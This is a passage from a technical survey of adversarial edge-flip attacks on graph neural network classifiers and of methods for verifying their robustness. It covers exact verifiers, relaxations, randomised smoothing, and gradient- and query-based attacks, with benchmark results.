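2. Run a quick test for a counterexample. Give every undecided pair its original state, run the classifier on the resulting graph, and stop if the prediction has changed.
3. Calculate an interval for every entry of every node's vector, layer by layer, that covers all possible decisions about the undecided pairs. With sum aggregation, an undecided neighbour counts towards the upper bound only if its contribution can be positive, and towards the lower bound only if it can be negative. Pooling and the final layer turn these into an interval for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the original class is at least the highest possible score of every other class, this branch contains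 no attack. (The paper prints this comparison the wrong way round.)
4. Otherwise, pick an undecided pair and create two branches. Flip the pair in the first branch, which uses one unit of the budget, and keep its original state in the second. Repeat from step 2 in each branch.

A branch with no budget left contains only one graph, and the quick test is conclusive for that graph. The search therefore always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time.

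For the ring at a global budget of 1, the first check is inconclusive, because each of the five nodes could gain a neighbour and the upper bound on s is 5. Suppose the search then tries chords 1–3, 3–5, 5–2 and 2–4 in turn. Flipping any one of them gives s = 2, so the prediction does not change. After the search rules out all four, only chord 4–1 remains. Only nodes 1 and 4 can still gain a neighbour, so s is at most 2 and the prediction is robust. The search takes nine checks and never branches on the ring's own edges, while exhaustive search would check 11 graphs. At a budget of 2, the search flips 1–3 and then 3–5, and finds an adversarial graph on its third check.

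Several refinements make the search faster. After each decision, Roblight recalculates only the vectors and intervals that the decision can affect. It also multiplies each neighbour's vector by the weight matrix before adding up the neighbours. The network's output is the same in either order, but adding first gives wider intervals, because it can treat the same neighbour as present for one entry of the vector and absent for another. Single-node problems on Cora with sum aggregation took 0.002 seconds on average with all refinements, compared with 5.1 seconds without any.

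Using the budget to tighten the intervals had almost no effect in these tests, whereas it made SCIP three times as fast. The tests covered only deletions around single nodes, at a budget of 10, so the budget may matter more for whole graphs.

### How large a classifier exact methods can handle

Lu and colleagues compared Roblight with SCIP-MPNN on whole-graph classifiers with sum aggregation and four message-passing layers of width 16. Each program had 600 seconds per problem. SCIP-MPNN tests only one rival class, so the comparison uses this weaker form of robustness.

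| Data set | Problems | Solved by Roblight | Solved by SCIP-MPNN | Proved robust by Roblight | Proved robust by SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 1,128 | 478 | 58 | 5 |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 3,385 | 672 | 559 | 48 |

On MUTAG, Roblight took 0.14 seconds on average, and SCIP-MPNN took 129 seconds for the problems it solved. Part of this gap comes from the solver, since Lu and colleagues ran SCIP-MPNN with SCIP because of the bug in Gurobi. Gurobi was roughly three or more times as fast in tests by Hojny and colleagues, but that is probably far too little to close the gap. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Roblight outperforms GNNev. However, GNNev handles feature changes, and methods built on mixed-integer solvers can produce a record of the proof for another program to check, while Roblight does neither.

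The two groups' results conflict on the robustness of mean aggregation. Liu and colleagues found networks with mean aggregation more vulnerable than the others. In the whole-graph experiments by Lu and colleagues, which tested all rival classes, mean aggregation gave the largest number of robust predictions. On MUTAG it gave 224, compared with 58 for sum and 3 for max, and on ENZYMES it gave 280, compared with 160 for sum and 115 for max. The networks and the permitted edits differed, so neither result shows that one function is more robust in general.

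Exact verification is still limited to small networks. Lu and colleagues know of no exact results from any tool beyond four layers of width 32, and their whole-graph tests used width 16. They say Roblight can handle more than four layers, but they give no figures because the other tools timed out on every example.

A newer general verification toolbox, described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), does not raise this limit for edge flips. It now supports graph neural networks, but it covers uncertain node and edge features, not uncertainty about which edges exist. Its graph experiments checked whether predicted voltages stayed within safe limits in ten instances of a power grid with 24 connection points. The toolbox replaces ReLU with a looser approximation, so some of its answers are "unknown".

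### Convex relaxation

A program can also stop after solving the first relaxation, which avoids branching, the step that can take exponential time. A positive lower bound then certifies the prediction, but a negative one is inconclusive. For the ring at a budget of 1, the relaxation above gives −1 even with the tighter limits, so it fails to certify the prediction even though the prediction is robust.

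Jin, Shi and colleagues' 2020 certificate for whole-graph classification uses convex relaxation, which replaces the set of possible input and output combinations with a larger set that has no gaps or dents, so that a program can find the minimum efficiently. Hojny and colleagues note that this certificate relaxes ReLU but does not tighten the bounds on ReLU's inputs, so their own bounds could in principle improve on it.

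Another limitation is that the certificate is valid for a modified graph convolutional network rather than the standard one. The standard network divides each message between two nodes by the square root of the product of their degrees, counting each node as its own neighbour. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, point out that Jin, Shi and colleagues, like the earlier work they extend, divide by one node's degree instead. Extending the certificate to the standard network would require an additional bound on the difference between the two networks.

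### Uncertain edges

Ladner and colleagues certify the standard network over several message-passing layers. They divide the edges into fixed and uncertain ones, and compute a set containing the network's output for every combination of uncertain edges. If the original class has the highest score everywhere in that set, the prediction is robust. The certificate has no flip budget, so it covers an attacker who deletes all the uncertain edges at once.

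Ladner and colleagues give each uncertain edge a weight between 0 and 1 and track how the weight affects the rest of the calculation. They do this with polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre plus a sum of terms, each a fixed vector multiplied by powers of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Because the same unknown can appear in several places, the calculation keeps track of which numbers depend on the same edge. Plain intervals lose this information. If w lies between 0 and 1, then w − w is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and returns the range from −1 to 1. In a three-node example, plain intervals gave an output range so wide that the more precise set would barely have been visible beside it.

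With h uncertain edges and k message-passing layers, the number of terms grows at most in proportion to h^(3k). This bound is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges, whereas checking every combination of them takes 2^h runs of the classifier. But the bound is exponential in the number of layers. With three layers, doubling the number of uncertain edges could multiply the number of terms by 512.

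Ladner and colleagues tested networks wider than any in the exact experiments, with three message-passing layers of width 64, on 50 graphs at a time from ENZYMES and PROTEINS. They certified almost all the PROTEINS graphs but a smaller share of the ENZYMES graphs, possibly in part because nodes with few neighbours make the square-root approximation less accurate. Node features could change by at most 0.001 after normalisation. The attacker could only delete edges, and enough edges stayed fixed to keep every graph connected. The high success rate on PROTEINS therefore does not cover attacks that add edges.

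### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies a graph by a vote over many noisy copies of it. To make each copy, the method flips each node pair with a fixed probability, adding an edge if the pair had none and removing the edge if it had one. It then runs the original classifier on every copy and returns the most common class. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for large neural networks, but the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original classifier.

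The certificate relies on the fact that similar graphs produce similar noisy copies. Suppose the flip probability is 20%, and compare the ring with a graph that differs from it in one pair of nodes. This pair matches the ring in 80% of the ring's copies but in only 20% of the other graph's copies. Copies that match the ring at this pair are therefore four times as common for the ring, and the remaining copies are four times as common for the other graph.

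Let q be the share of the ring's copies that the classifier assigns to class A, and suppose that q is more than 0.8. The worst case for class A is that it wins all the copies that are typical of the ring and only q − 0.8 of the rest. Its share of the vote on the other graph is then

0.2 + 4·(q − 0.8).

If q is above 0.875, this is more than half, and no single flip can change the outcome of the vote, whatever the classifier.

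For the ring classifier, q is about 0.83, so the method gives no certificate, even though the vote is robust to one flip. If the attacker adds a chord, class A still gets about 66% of the vote, and deleting an edge increases its share. The method cannot certify this robustness because it uses only q, and another classifier with the same q might not be robust to one flip.

The ring has only 1,024 possible noisy copies, so q can be calculated exactly. An 18-atom molecule has 2¹⁵³, so a program has to estimate q from a random sample. It then uses a cautious estimate that is below the true q with high probability, for example 99.9%. The certificate is therefore only probabilistic, because an unlucky sample can lead the program to certify a vote that an attacker could change. For this reason, Liu and colleagues do not consider such guarantees directly comparable with those of exact verifiers.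 A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate, but cannot produce a certificate when the true q is too low, as it is for the ring.

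## Searching with gradients

Exact verifiers can handle only small networks, but an attacker needs just one adversarial graph and can search for it without a guarantee of success. A white-box attacker can calculate how much a small change in each edge would change the margin, and choose flips accordingly. One such calculation covers every node pair, whereas testing the flips separately takes one run of the classifier per pair. However, real edges are either present or absent, so the calculation only estimates the effect of a flip.

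### The gradient of an edge

Dai and colleagues attach a coefficient α[u,v] to every pair of nodes, whether or not they share an edge, and let each node sum over all the others:

new h(v) = ReLU( U·h(v) + W·Σ α[u,v]·h(u) + b ).

If α equals the adjacency matrix, this is the original network. But the formula also works for fractional values of α[u,v], such as 0.01 or 0.99, so the loss has a derivative with respect to each coefficient. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds all these derivatives in one backward pass through the layers. Each coefficient appears in every layer, so its derivative is the sum of the contributions from all layers.

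Suppose the attacker wants to increase a loss, such as the negative of the margin. A positive derivative favors adding the edge, and a negative one favors deleting it. If the derivative is positive but the edge already exists, or negative but the edge is missing, the attacker leaves the pair alone.

For the ring classifier, the negative margin is s − 2.5, where s is the sum of ReLU(degree − 2) over the nodes. Every feature is 1, so the derivative for a pair is the number of its end nodes whose ReLU has a positive input. An input of exactly 0 is a special case, because ReLU has a kink there, with slope 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, note that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, returns 0. With that convention, the ring with chord 1–3 has these derivatives:

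| Pair | Edge now? | Derivative | Actual change in s after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | 2 | −2 |
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 5–1 | yes | 1 | −1 |
| 4–5 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1–4, 3–5 | no | 1 | +2 |
| 2–4, 2–5 | no | 0 | +2 |

The derivatives predict the effects of the deletions exactly but underestimate those of the additions. A derivative is the slope at the current graph, while a flip moves the coefficient from 0 to 1. Both end nodes of chord 2–4 start at the kink, so the slope is 0 even though adding the chord changes the prediction.

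### Greedy flips

GradArgmax, the white-box attack by Dai and colleagues, greedily selects the pair whose derivative has the largest absolute value, adds or deletes the edge according to the sign, and repeats until the budget is used up. It skips any flip that the threat model forbids. On the ring with one chord, pair 1–3 has the largest derivative, but its sign means "add" and the edge already exists. The best available flips are then 1–4 and 3–5, and either one makes the graph adversarial.

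Pooling can make it harder to tell useful edge flips from useless ones. When a classifier sums its node vectors, backpropagation sends the same gradient to every node. Mean pooling does the same, but divides the gradient by the number of nodes. The derivatives for different edges then differ only because of the node features and which ReLUs are active, so if most nodes look alike, most derivatives do too. Dai and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why GradArgmax did worse than their black-box attacks in most whole-graph tests. It did well in attacks on single-node classification, where the loss depends on one node's vector and there is no pooling.

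A greedy search also picks one flip at a time, so it can miss flips that work only in combination, as the subset-sum example showed.

### Projected gradient descent

Xu and colleagues adjust all the flips together instead. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), replaces each yes-or-no flip variable with a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of making that flip. The budget then limits the sum of these numbers. The attack works as follows:

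1. Choose starting values for all the flip variables.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move every variable a small step in the direction that helps the attacker.
3. Project the result back onto the permitted set, meaning the nearest point at which every variable is between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most Δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Xu and colleagues plot 200 iterations, with steps that shrink over time.
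5. Draw random graphs by making each flip with its probability. Discard any graph that exceeds the budget and keep the one with the best loss. Xu and colleagues draw 20.

The projection in step 3 first clips the values, setting negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1. If the sum is then within the budget Δ, the projection is done. Otherwise, it subtracts the same number μ from each of the unclipped values and clips again, with μ chosen so that the sum is exactly Δ. For example, if a gradient step gives 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 and the budget is 1, clipping alone gives a sum of 2. Subtracting μ = 0.45 before clipping gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which sum to 1. A program can find μ by bisection, halving the interval that contains it until the error is small enough.

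On the ring at a budget of 2, PGD could end with a value of 0.4 for each of the five chords. Each node then gains 0.8 of a neighbour, so s = 4 and the margin is −1.5, the same as with two whole chords. A random draw from these probabilities contains exactly two chords 35% of the time, too few to change the prediction 34% of the time, and more than the budget allows 32% of the time. Twenty draws are therefore almost certain to include a successful one.

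Xu and colleagues tested PGD only on single-node classification, with a budget of 5% of the edges. On Cora, a graph convolutional network misclassified 18.2% of test nodes before the attack, 25.2% after a greedy gradient attack and 28.0% after PGD with the cross-entropy loss. On Citeseer, the figures were 28.9%, 34.6% and 36.0%.

### Searching in blocks

PGD stores a value and a gradient for every node pair. An 18-atom molecule has 153 pairs, but PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, has 194 million. Geisler and colleagues estimate that an attack on PubMed that uses a full adjacency matrix takes about 20 GB of memory, although the final attack flips only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

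Their alternative, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of b pairs and treats all other flip variables as 0. Each iteration takes a gradient step and a projection within the block, then replaces some of the pairs with new random ones. If at most half the values are non-zero, it replaces all the pairs at 0. Otherwise, it replaces the half with the lowest values. After a set number of iterations, the attack keeps the block fixed while it fine-tunes the values, then samples a discrete graph from them. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds on PR-BCD, describes drawing several samples and returning the best.

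The extra memory depends on b, not on the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues attacked all nodes at once in a graph of 2.5 million nodes, and single nodes in a graph of 111 million. On small graphs, PR-BCD was about as effective as PGD across a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, since a small block may never include some useful pairs. All these results are for node classification.

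The same approach can be adapted to graphs that allow several edges between two nodes. An adjacency matrix cannot distinguish these edges, so Heijmans (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, uses an incidence matrix, which has one column per edge. In the application to money laundering, each payment between two accounts is an edge, and the attacker redirects payments. The classifier labels accounts, so this is also a single-node task. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) also applies PR-BCD to incidence matrices, and notes that a block must contain at least Δ edges, or the attacker cannot use the whole budget.

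According to Foth and colleagues, Gosch, Geisler and others added local constraints to PR-BCD in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Local budgets complicate the projection, because each pair counts towards the budgets of two nodes. Subtracting one common number is no longer enough, and the nearest permitted point has the form

clip( a[u,v] − μ − λ[u] − λ[v] ),

where a[u,v] is the value after the gradient step and λ[u] is an additional reduction for node u, which is 0 if that node is within its budget.

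Sampling also becomes less reliable. The solution with 0.4 on every chord satisfies a local budget of 1, since the values at each node add up to 0.8. But half the pairs of chords share a node and break the local budget, so the fraction of successful draws falls from 35% to 17%.

### Good fractions, bad graphs

The relaxed attack on the ring was no better than a real one, and sampling soon found an adversarial graph, but neither outcome is guaranteed. In the subset-sum example, the neighbours' features 4, 5, 8 and −8 add up to x = 9, and the attacker needs x = 0. Within the budget, the only way to achieve this is to delete the edges from 4 and 5.

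With fractional flips, the attacker can delete the whole edge from 8 and a quarter of the edge from 4. That gives x = 9 − 8 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible score for class 2. Sampling deletes only the edge from 8 in 75% of draws, leaving x = 1, and both edges in the other 25%, leaving x = −3. The prediction stays class 2 in both cases, so drawing more samples cannot help.

Other fractional solutions with the same score are more useful. A single gradient step from 0, of the right length, deletes about 34% of the edge from 4, 43% of the edge from 5 and 69% of the edge from 8, which also gives x = 0. Rounding each number to the nearest whole flip deletes only the edge from 8 and fails, but a random draw succeeds 4.6% of the time, so 20 draws have about a 61% chance of finding the attack. This solution and the useless one have the same relaxed loss, so minimizing that loss with PGD does not favor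 the useful one.

A negative relaxed margin doesn't prove that an attack exists. If the target in the subset-sum problem were 7, no combination of 4, 5 and 8 would reach it, but fractional deletions could still bring x to 0. Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, so a positive relaxed margin doesn't rule out an attack. The subset-sum example also applies to whole graphs, with the small change to the final layer described earlier.

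### Gradients without a signal

A gradient search can also fail because the gradient is 0 at the starting graph. In the unmodified ring, every node has degree 2, so every ReLU has an input of exactly 0. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, which makes all ten derivatives 0. GradArgmax then cannot rank the pairs, and PGD started from 0 never moves, even though adding any two chords would change the prediction.

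If the software used a slope of 1 at the kink instead, every pair would have a derivative of 2. The five ring edges already exist, so only the chords would remain as candidates, and adding any two of them succeeds. Whether this attack works therefore depends on the software's convention for the slope at the kink.

Foth and colleagues argue that networks rarely reach such points in practice, and that a one-sided slope is informative when they do. Exact zeros are unlikely in a trained network with arbitrary weights, but the same failure occurs without a kink if the bias in the example is −2.1 instead of −2. Every ReLU in the ring then has an input of −0.1, where the slope is 0 under any convention. The attack still succeeds with two chords, which raise s to 3.6 or 3.7, above the constant score of 2.5.

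Starting from small positive flip values doesn't always solve the problem. PR-BCD gives every pair in its block a small minimum value. If the block contains all ten pairs of the ring with equal values, each node gains as much from its two chords as it loses from its two ring edges, so it stays at the kink. Unequal values usually push some node above the kink, but with a bias of −2.1 a node has to gain more than 0.1 of a neighbour before any gradient appears. Starting from several random graphs within the budget is more dependable. Once one chord is in place, two nodes are active in either version of the classifier, and the gradient leads to a second chord.

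### Attacks on graph transformers

The study of graph transformers by Foth and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on whole-graph classifiers. In a graph transformer, each node takes a weighted average over all the nodes, not only its neighbours. Information about the edges enters the network in other ways, for example through node degrees, shortest paths, random walks or the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Many of these calculations make no sense for fractional edges, so PGD and PR-BCD cannot be applied directly.

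Foth and colleagues replace such calculations with continuous versions. Each replacement must agree with the original on real graphs, change continuously between them, and not add much computation. Graphormer, for instance, has a separate learned vector for each degree. For a node of degree 2.4, the attack uses 60% of the vector for degree 2 and 40% of the vector for degree 3. For shortest paths, the attack gives an edge with probability p a length of 1/p, so that a very unlikely edge rarely provides a shortcut.

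Two of the data sets contain news stories shared on social media, and the task is to decide whether a story is fake. Each graph is a tree of retweets, with 58 nodes on average in *gossipcop* and 131 in *politifact*. The attacker inserts users from other trees, as if those users had retweeted the story. The story doesn't change, so its true class should stay the same. If every user in the other *gossipcop* trees is a candidate, an average tree has roughly 18 million possible links to new users, so block methods matter even for small graphs.

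Foth and colleagues weight each node by its estimated probability of being connected to the tree, so that an inserted user with a link probability of 1% barely affects the pooled result. The table gives accuracy on 50 test graphs, averaged over four runs, with a budget of 10% of the edges. The random search ran the classifier as many times as the gradient attack did.

| Classifier | Data set | No attack | Random search | Gradient attack |
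|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | *politifact* | 92.0% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| Graphormer | *gossipcop* | 98.0% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
| GRIT | *politifact* | 98.0% | 76.0% | 34.5% |
| GRIT | *gossipcop* | 84.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| SAN | *politifact* | 86.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| SAN | *gossipcop* | 98.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Gradients helped a great deal against Graphormer and against GRIT on *politifact*. In some cases, a budget of 2%, or about one edge in an average *gossipcop* tree, was enough to halve a model's accuracy. A graph convolutional network was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

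SAN, which uses eigenvectors, may look the most robust only because the gradient attack is weak against it. On *gossipcop*, random search did more damage than the gradient attack. On *politifact*, the gradient attack became stronger, reducing accuracy to 77.0%, when Foth and colleagues switched off the gradients through SAN's attention and eigenvectors and kept only those through the node weights.

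The node weights also strengthened the attack on GRIT. Its accuracy on *politifact* under attack was 34.5% with them and 54.5% without them, so a study that left them out would have overestimated GRIT's robustness by 20 percentage points.

The task on Reddit Threads is to decide whether a thread is a discussion from the pattern of replies alone. Random search never worked well there, but gradient attacks that could change up to 80% of the edges brought most models close to 0% accuracy. Such large changes could well alter a thread's true class, so the results for smaller budgets are more informative. SAN was again the exception, because graphs made to fool a graph convolutional network lowered its accuracy more than the attack designed for SAN did. Foth and colleagues recommend testing a new architecture on graphs that fool other models before designing an attack for it.

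### Weak attacks and apparent robustness

The same problem affected earlier research on defences for single-node classification. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, for instance by computing gradients through the defended network. A non-adaptive attack is designed for another model, often an undefended one, and may fail only because the defence blocks that particular attack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that evaluations of defences against edge changes had been too optimistic because they used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. For example, they tested Cosine-GCN, which filters edges by the similarity of the nodes' features, on a citation network with 169,000 nodes. The defence was somewhat robust to a non-adaptive attack, but under adaptive PR-BCD it did slightly worse than an undefended graph convolutional network.

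The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues shows how much a classifier's measured robustness can depend on the choice of attack. It covers seven attacks on single-node classifiers in about 453,000 experiments, and tunes each classifier on validation data before attacking it. On Squirrel, a network whose neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes, Nettack fooled a graph convolutional network on 1.9% of target nodes with one edge change per target, while PR-BCD fooled the same type of network on 69.9%.

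PR-BCD was the weak attack in other tests. The benchmark mostly computes PR-BCD's changes on a substitute graph convolutional network, and the attack lost much of its advantage against classifiers of a different design. On the 169,000-node citation network, with five changes per target, it made GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, misclassify 28.0% of target nodes. SGA, which searches only a small region around the target, reached 71.3%, and a simple baseline that selects nodes by degree and features, without gradients, reached 34.7%. SGA can't restrict its search this way when attacking the classification of a whole graph, because pooling makes every region relevant.

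GraphSAGE's error rate under PR-BCD fell from 24.7% with two changes to 22.0% with three. This is another sign of an incomplete search, because the best attack can never get worse as the budget grows. However, a difference this small could also be due to variation between runs.

Poor evaluation can also make classifiers look more fragile than they are. Many studies choose target nodes without regard to degree, and so include few well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. Tuning the classifier before testing it can also change the result. Tuned classifiers were generally more vulnerable than those with fixed settings on Cora and Citeseer, but some were more robust on PubMed.

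The benchmark's results for defended classifiers need particular caution because Ngo and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks designed to defeat a specific defence. GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to suspicious edges, reduced the average error rate to 5.0% on three citation networks with one change per target. The results for the adaptive and non-adaptive versions of PR-BCD differed only marginally, which is some evidence that the defences are not merely blocking one version of the attack, but does not rule out a stronger attack built around GNNGuard's weaknesses.

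On Chameleon, another network in which neighbours often differ in class, GNNGuard removed every edge and no attack caused any errors. This reflects over-robustness, because the classifier no longer uses the edges.

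## Searching with queries to the classifier

An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier can still submit changed graphs and compare the answers. Queries give no gradient, but each answer is for a real graph, so the attack avoids the error of rounding fractional flips to whole ones. It also works on any kind of classifier, including one whose gradients are zero. However, it can need many queries. Trying every set of up to two flips in an 18-atom molecule takes nearly 12,000. Query attacks therefore differ mainly in how they choose which graphs to submit.

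### Genetic search

Dai and colleagues propose a genetic algorithm for an attacker who sees the classifier's scores. It keeps a population of 100 changed versions of the graph and improves them over ten rounds of four steps each.

1. Submit every graph in the population and calculate its loss, which is higher when the classifier is less sure of the original class.
2. Choose parents, either by taking the graphs with the highest loss or by drawing at random with higher odds for those graphs.
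3. Combine pairs of parents. A child has all the edges that both parents have, and a random selection of the edges that only one of them has.
4. Mutate some children by moving one end of a flipped edge to another node.

Suppose one parent is the ring with chord 1–3 and the other is the ring with chord 3–5. The classifier still predicts "not bipartite" for both. A child that inherits both chords is adversarial at a global budget of 2.

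The algorithm needs scores because they show which unsuccessful graphs came closest to succeeding. With labels alone, selection would be random until the first success. A full run takes about 1,000 queries per graph.

### Reinforcement learning with two node choices

Dai and colleagues' other black-box attack, RL-S2V, learns a strategy from many graphs instead of starting afresh on each one. It treats an attack as a game with a fixed number of moves, one per flip. The attacker receives a reward only after the last move, 1 if the prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. The reward depends only on the predicted class, so label-only queries are enough.

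The attacker learns to estimate the final reward that each possible move leads to, assuming the best moves afterwards. A move is a pair of nodes, and a graph with 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs. RL-S2V splits the move into two choices, a node u and then its partner v:

Q₁(G, u) = max over v of Q₂(G, u, v),

Q₂(G, u, v) = max over u′ of Q₁(G′, u′), where G′ is G with the pair u, v flipped.

For the last move, Q₂ equals the reward. With 50 nodes, the attacker now compares 50 values for the first choice and 49 for the second.

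On the ring with a budget of 2, adding chord 1–3 has value 1 because any second chord then changes the prediction. Deleting edge 1–2 has value −1 because no second flip can then change it. Node 1 therefore has value 1 as a first choice, as does every other node, and the choice of partner decides whether the attack succeeds. The method looks further ahead than a greedy attack by giving the first chord a high value even though that chord does not change the label.

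The attacker can only approximate these exact values by playing many games and submitting the final graphs. A graph neural network computes both functions from the graph's structure, so the attacker can apply them to graphs not used in training.

### The connected-components experiment

To test these attacks on whole graphs, Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three connected components. They used the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins each pair of nodes with the same probability. They trained structure2vec classifiers with two to five message-passing steps to count the components. One test set had 1,500 graphs and another had 150.

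The equivalence indicator rejected any edit that changed the number of components, so every changed prediction was a real error. Wan and colleagues report that the attacker could make only one edit, and they repeated the experiment on the smallest graphs under the same limit. They could use the original graphs because Dai and colleagues had published their data, code and trained classifiers.

The table gives accuracy on the larger test set for classifiers with four message-passing steps.

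| Attack | Access | 15–20 nodes | 40–50 nodes | 90–100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.87% | 97.53% | 98.73% |
| Random edit | none | 95.13% | 82.80% | 80.93% |
| GradArgmax | white-box | 95.80% | 70.53% | 67.80% |
| RL-S2V | labels | 70.20% | 58.73% | 64.47% |
| Genetic algorithm | scores | 65.33% | 53.70% | 61.60% |

The white-box attack used the most information but did worse than both query attacks at every graph size. On the smallest graphs, it did no better than a random edit. RL-S2V came within about five percentage points of the genetic algorithm, although it used only labels.

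Extra message-passing steps made the classifier more robust on small graphs but less robust on larger ones. Under the genetic algorithm attack, accuracy on graphs with 15–20 nodes rose from 39.87% with two steps to 85.87% with five. On graphs with 40–50 nodes, it fell from 59.53% to 42.48%, even though accuracy without an attack rose from 92.60% to 97.93%. Five steps may cover most of a small graph but not a larger one.

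With a budget of one edit, an attacker can try every edit. A graph with 15–20 nodes has 105 to 190 node pairs, so this would take at most 190 queries per graph and give the exact robust accuracy. If the same budget applied to the graphs with 40–50 nodes, an exhaustive search would take 780 to 1,225 queries, about as many as the genetic algorithm uses. Dai and colleagues ran an exhaustive attack for single nodes but report none for whole graphs, so the figure of 53.70% is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

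The random baseline is also weaker than it looks. Wan and colleagues point out that it used only one random edit per graph. When they allowed up to 400 random queries on the smallest graphs, random search became a very strong baseline, since 400 exceeds the number of possible edits. On graphs this small, a better search method can save queries but cannot find many attacks that random search would miss given enough queries.

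RL-S2V learned its strategy by querying the classifier on the first test set, then attacked the 150 graphs in the other test set without any queries, which tested whether the strategy transfers. For 40–50 nodes and four steps, accuracy fell from 98.67% to 58.00%, compared with 86.00% after a random edit. The result is almost the same as on the graphs used for learning, so the classifier makes similar mistakes on different graphs. A genetic search starts again for each graph, so it cannot exploit this similarity.

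However, the learning phase requires many queries. Wan and colleagues found that RL-S2V needed orders of magnitude more queries in total than their own attack, which used at most 100 per graph.

### Bayesian optimisation

GRABNEL, the attack by Wan and colleagues, reduces the number of queries by building a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and predicts the classifier's loss on any edited graph. The attacker can test thousands of candidates on the surrogate and submit only the promising ones to the classifier. The loss is the negative of the margin, so a positive value means the attack has succeeded.

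The surrogate cannot take a graph directly as input, so GRABNEL uses the Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure to turn the graph into a list of counts. The procedure gives each node a new label based on its own label and its neighbours' labels, and GRABNEL counts how often each label occurs. When all nodes start with the same label, one round is equivalent to counting how many nodes have each degree. Wan and colleagues found that one round worked well.

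The surrogate is a Bayesian linear regression on these counts, so it returns a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Its prior pushes the weights of unhelpful counts towards zero. A linear model fits the ring classifier's loss exactly. The loss is −2.5 for both the plain ring and the ring with one edge deleted, and −0.5 for the ring with one chord. The chord creates two nodes of degree 3, so an ordinary linear fit to these three queries adds 1 for each such node. Two crossing chords create four such nodes, and the fit correctly predicts a loss of −2.5 + 4 = 1.5 without another query to the classifier.

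GRABNEL also limits the search by choosing one edge at a time. With a budget of Δ flips, it divides the permitted queries into Δ stages.

1. Submit some random graphs that are one flip away from the current base graph, and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Use a genetic algorithm to find candidates with a high expected improvement, the average amount by which a graph should beat the best loss so far. This measure favours graphs with a high predicted loss or high uncertainty. The genetic algorithm queries only the surrogate.
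3. Submit the best few candidates to the classifier. Stop if one of them changes the prediction, and otherwise refit the surrogate and return to step 2.
4. When the stage has used its share of queries, make the graph with the highest loss the new base graph and start the next stage.

This strategy is greedy, but a later stage can reverse an earlier flip. It tries two flips only after failing with one, so successful attacks tend to be small.

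Wan and colleagues tested GRABNEL only on whole-graph classifiers. On three of the four standard data sets, they capped the number of flips at 3% of the square of the number of nodes. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, whose graphs are sparse, the cap was 3% of the number of edges. They allowed 40 queries per permitted flip, up to 20,000 per graph. For a graph of average size, these rules give the following limits.

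| Data set | Nodes | Edges | Flips allowed | Queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 13.0 | 65.9 | 5 | 200 |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 72.8 | 45 | 1,800 |
| COLLAB | 74.5 | 2,457.8 | 166 | 6,640 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 508.8 | 594.9 | 17 | 680 |

The next table gives the accuracy of a graph convolutional network. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the share of correctly classified graphs that GRABNEL caused the network to misclassify.

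| Data set | No attack | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Gradient (white-box) | GRABNEL | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 50.5% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 39.3% | 45.2% | 10% |
| PROTEINS | 71.7% | 19.5% | 14.9% | 50.6% | 10.8% | 85% |
| COLLAB | 79.7% | 67.0% | 58.6% | 36.7% | 35.4% | 56% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 45.2% | 32.8% | 28.3% | not reported | 23.7% | 47% |

Against a graph isomorphism network, another message-passing model, the success rates were 22%, 85%, 29% and 40%.

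The PROTEINS result used a very large budget. For an average graph, 45 flips are equal in number to more than 60% of the edges, and nobody checked whether the true class stayed the same. Results with smaller budgets are more credible. With a budget of 0.1% of the squared number of nodes, which is one flip for an average protein, GRABNEL still reduced accuracy to 52.6%.

To test how much the surrogate contributes, Wan and colleagues replaced it with random choices but kept the stages. On PROTEINS at the full budget, this version did as well as GRABNEL, reducing accuracy to 10.1%, compared with 10.8% for GRABNEL. At the tightest budget it left accuracy at 60.5%, about eight percentage points higher than GRABNEL did. On COLLAB, whose graphs are larger, the difference was 14 points even at the full budget. So choosing edges one at a time is enough when successful attacks are plentiful, but the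 surrogate helps when they are rare.

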